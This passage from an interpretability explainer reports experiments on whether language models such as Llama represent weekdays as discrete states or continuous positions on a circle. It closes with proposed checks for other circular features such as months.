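A point between two weekdays could instead mean that the model is unsure which day is correct. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." For all 21 pairs of days, they varied the wording in five steps from certainty about one day to certainty about the other.

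When the two days were two or three apart, the activations formed two clusters, each in the direction of one of the days. Greater uncertainty shortened the vectors without turning them towards the other day. They were 21 to 27% shorter when the wording favoured the two days equally than when the wording was certain. For days two apart, the average length fell from 0.56 to 0.43 ring radii, while the typical angle from the nearest day hardly changed. Neighbouring days are too close on the circle for the two clusters to separate cleanly.

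An equal mixture of the two day vectors would point halfway between the days. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the mixture would be shorter than a single day's vector by 10% for neighbouring days, 38% for days two apart and 78% for days three apart. The measured lengths and directions instead fit a representation that selects one day and gives it less weight.

Averaging activations can make a set of discrete states look like a continuous value. If half the sentences about Monday and Wednesday produce a Monday vector and the other half produce a Wednesday vector, their average points toward Tuesday, even though no sentence mentions Tuesday and no individual activation points there. Establishing that the space between two values is occupied therefore requires checking the individual activations.

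Gupta and colleagues read these activations at the full stop. They found that in ordinary web text the weekday is much harder to identify at later tokens than at its own name, so the signal may be weaker in this test than in the test with clock times.

### Weekdays in ordinary text

Specially written sentences could miss any values that normally fall between the weekdays on the circle, so Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They read the activation at the weekday in layer 28 of Llama. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the circle and the rest for the test.

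The scatter around each day was 0.65 ring radii and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the gaps between days at first seemed to be full. But the text before the weekday can shift an activation for reasons that have nothing to do with the day. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and some context adds (0, 0.5) to every day. Monday's angle then increases by 27 degrees, as if it had moved halfway to the next day. The same shift turns a day on the far side of the circle the other way, though, so the context hasn't moved all the days forward in the week.

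To remove such shifts, Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This removes any shift that affects all the days equally, but it would not remove a rotation around the centre of a circle of evenly spaced points, because that doesn't change the average. After the subtraction, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the points formed seven clusters, in nearly the same directions for every context.

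If the remaining scatter is equal in all directions, it corresponds to an error of about 9 degrees in the angle. The midpoint between two adjacent days is about 26 degrees from each, nearly three times that error, so few activations should lie there.

Before the subtraction, though, many activations projected to points between the days, and later layers receive the activations without the subtraction. The result means that a point's position between two days depends mostly on the context and doesn't indicate a time or a degree of doubt between them.

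### Why late interventions look smooth

Gupta and colleagues attribute the smooth behaviour that Wurgaft and colleagues observed to the layer used in that work. Near the end of a model, changes in the activation affect the scores of words fairly directly. A smooth change in the scores produces a smooth change in the probabilities, whatever the intermediate activations mean.

For example, suppose each day's score is 10 times the cosine of the angle between the activation and that day's direction. The model turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. When the activation is a quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday, Monday has a probability of about 87% and Tuesday about 13%. Halfway, they are equal. The probabilities change smoothly with the angle even if ordinary inputs only produce the seven vectors for the days.

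An early intervention passes through many more layers, and each one can pull the activation towards a day. Let u be the position between Monday, at 0, and Tuesday, at 1, and suppose that each layer changes it to

u − 0.1 sin(360° × u).

A point at 0.25 moves to 0.15 after one layer, 0.07 after two and 0.03 after three. Points just past the middle move towards Tuesday instead. One such layer barely distorts a smooth path, but many in a row turn it into steps.

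To check that the different sentences weren't the cause, Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurements with Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. Changing the activation of the starting day at layer 2 again produced steps, and sensitivity along the ring was 3.56 times as high between days as at them. Changing the activation at the end of the question in layer 28 gave a much smoother response.

Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would already have computed the geometry. They also acknowledge that in their tasks the concept is the output, and that they didn't manipulate intermediate steps of a computation. Their results still show that following the curve controls the answer better than following a straight line. But smooth control near the output isn't evidence that earlier layers use the values in between.

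The shifts that Engels and colleagues found are also real, since Gupta and colleagues reproduced them. But the newer experiments undermine the interpretation of the shifts as a clock running around the circle.

### How far the result extends

The evidence from clock times and ordinary text is stronger than that from sensitivity. Gupta and colleagues say further work must establish what causes the flat regions and whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations a model normally produces. Janiak and colleagues had also found a notable exception to their general pattern in Google's Gemma models.

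The spline could also cause the steps, because only the fitting method determines its path between the averages. If the model had meaningful intermediate activations slightly off this curve, moving along the spline would miss them, and the higher sensitivity could simply reflect a poor fit. Gupta and colleagues urge caution about fitted curves in general because of this possibility.

Weekdays are also especially likely to be represented as discrete states, because there are only seven and each has its own name. The result may not hold for colours, which Gupta and colleagues suggest testing next, or for quantities such as the character count in Claude, which takes many closely spaced values.

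### Checks for other features

Suppose a researcher has found a circle of months and wants to know whether its angle encodes the time of year or labels twelve months. Dates provide natural inputs between the averages, and three checks can use them:

1. **Do natural inputs fill the gaps?** Read the activation at "April" in "2 April", "16 April" and "30 April", with the number first so that it can affect the month's activation. Put the other months into the same sentences to remove shifts that the context causes in all of them. If the angle is continuous, it should advance through April and almost meet the angle for "1 May". Plot individual activations, since averages can fill a gap that contains no points.
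2. **Do intermediate points have intermediate effects at early layers?** Choose an effect that a mixture of the two neighbours wouldn't produce. The point halfway between the middle of April and the middle of May is the turn of the month. When the model has to supply a date, moving there should favour the first and last days of a month. An equal chance of saying "April" or "May" isn't enough.
3. **Do controls of equal size do less?** Compare the movement along the circle with a random change of the same length and with the shifts that unrelated words cause. Also include a change known to affect the predicted date, so that a lack of effect along the circle is informative.

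The first two checks can give conflicting results. If dates fill the gaps but interventions at early layers produce steps, the model may represent a continuous value that later layers round to a month. If the gaps are empty but the response is smooth, the network can interpolate between labels when an intervention forces it to, although ordinary inputs never require it.

With many discrete values, there may be no visible gaps between them. If 100 values were evenly spaced around a circle with the same scatter as the weekdays, they would be only 3.6 degrees apart and their clusters would overlap. Whole numbers can then behave almost like a continuous quantity, even though no input has a value halfway between two of them.

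Wurgaft and colleagues also studied a continuous quantity, the position of a car in a valley, by training a network to predict video frames of the car. Moving the activation along the fitted curve produced frames in which the car climbed the hill smoothly, while moving it along a straight line made the car's position blurred or ambiguous. Their numerical comparison partly builds in this agreement, because it calculates the probability of each position from the activation's distance to the averages. The frames are better evidence because the network has to generate an image of the car at each intermediate position.
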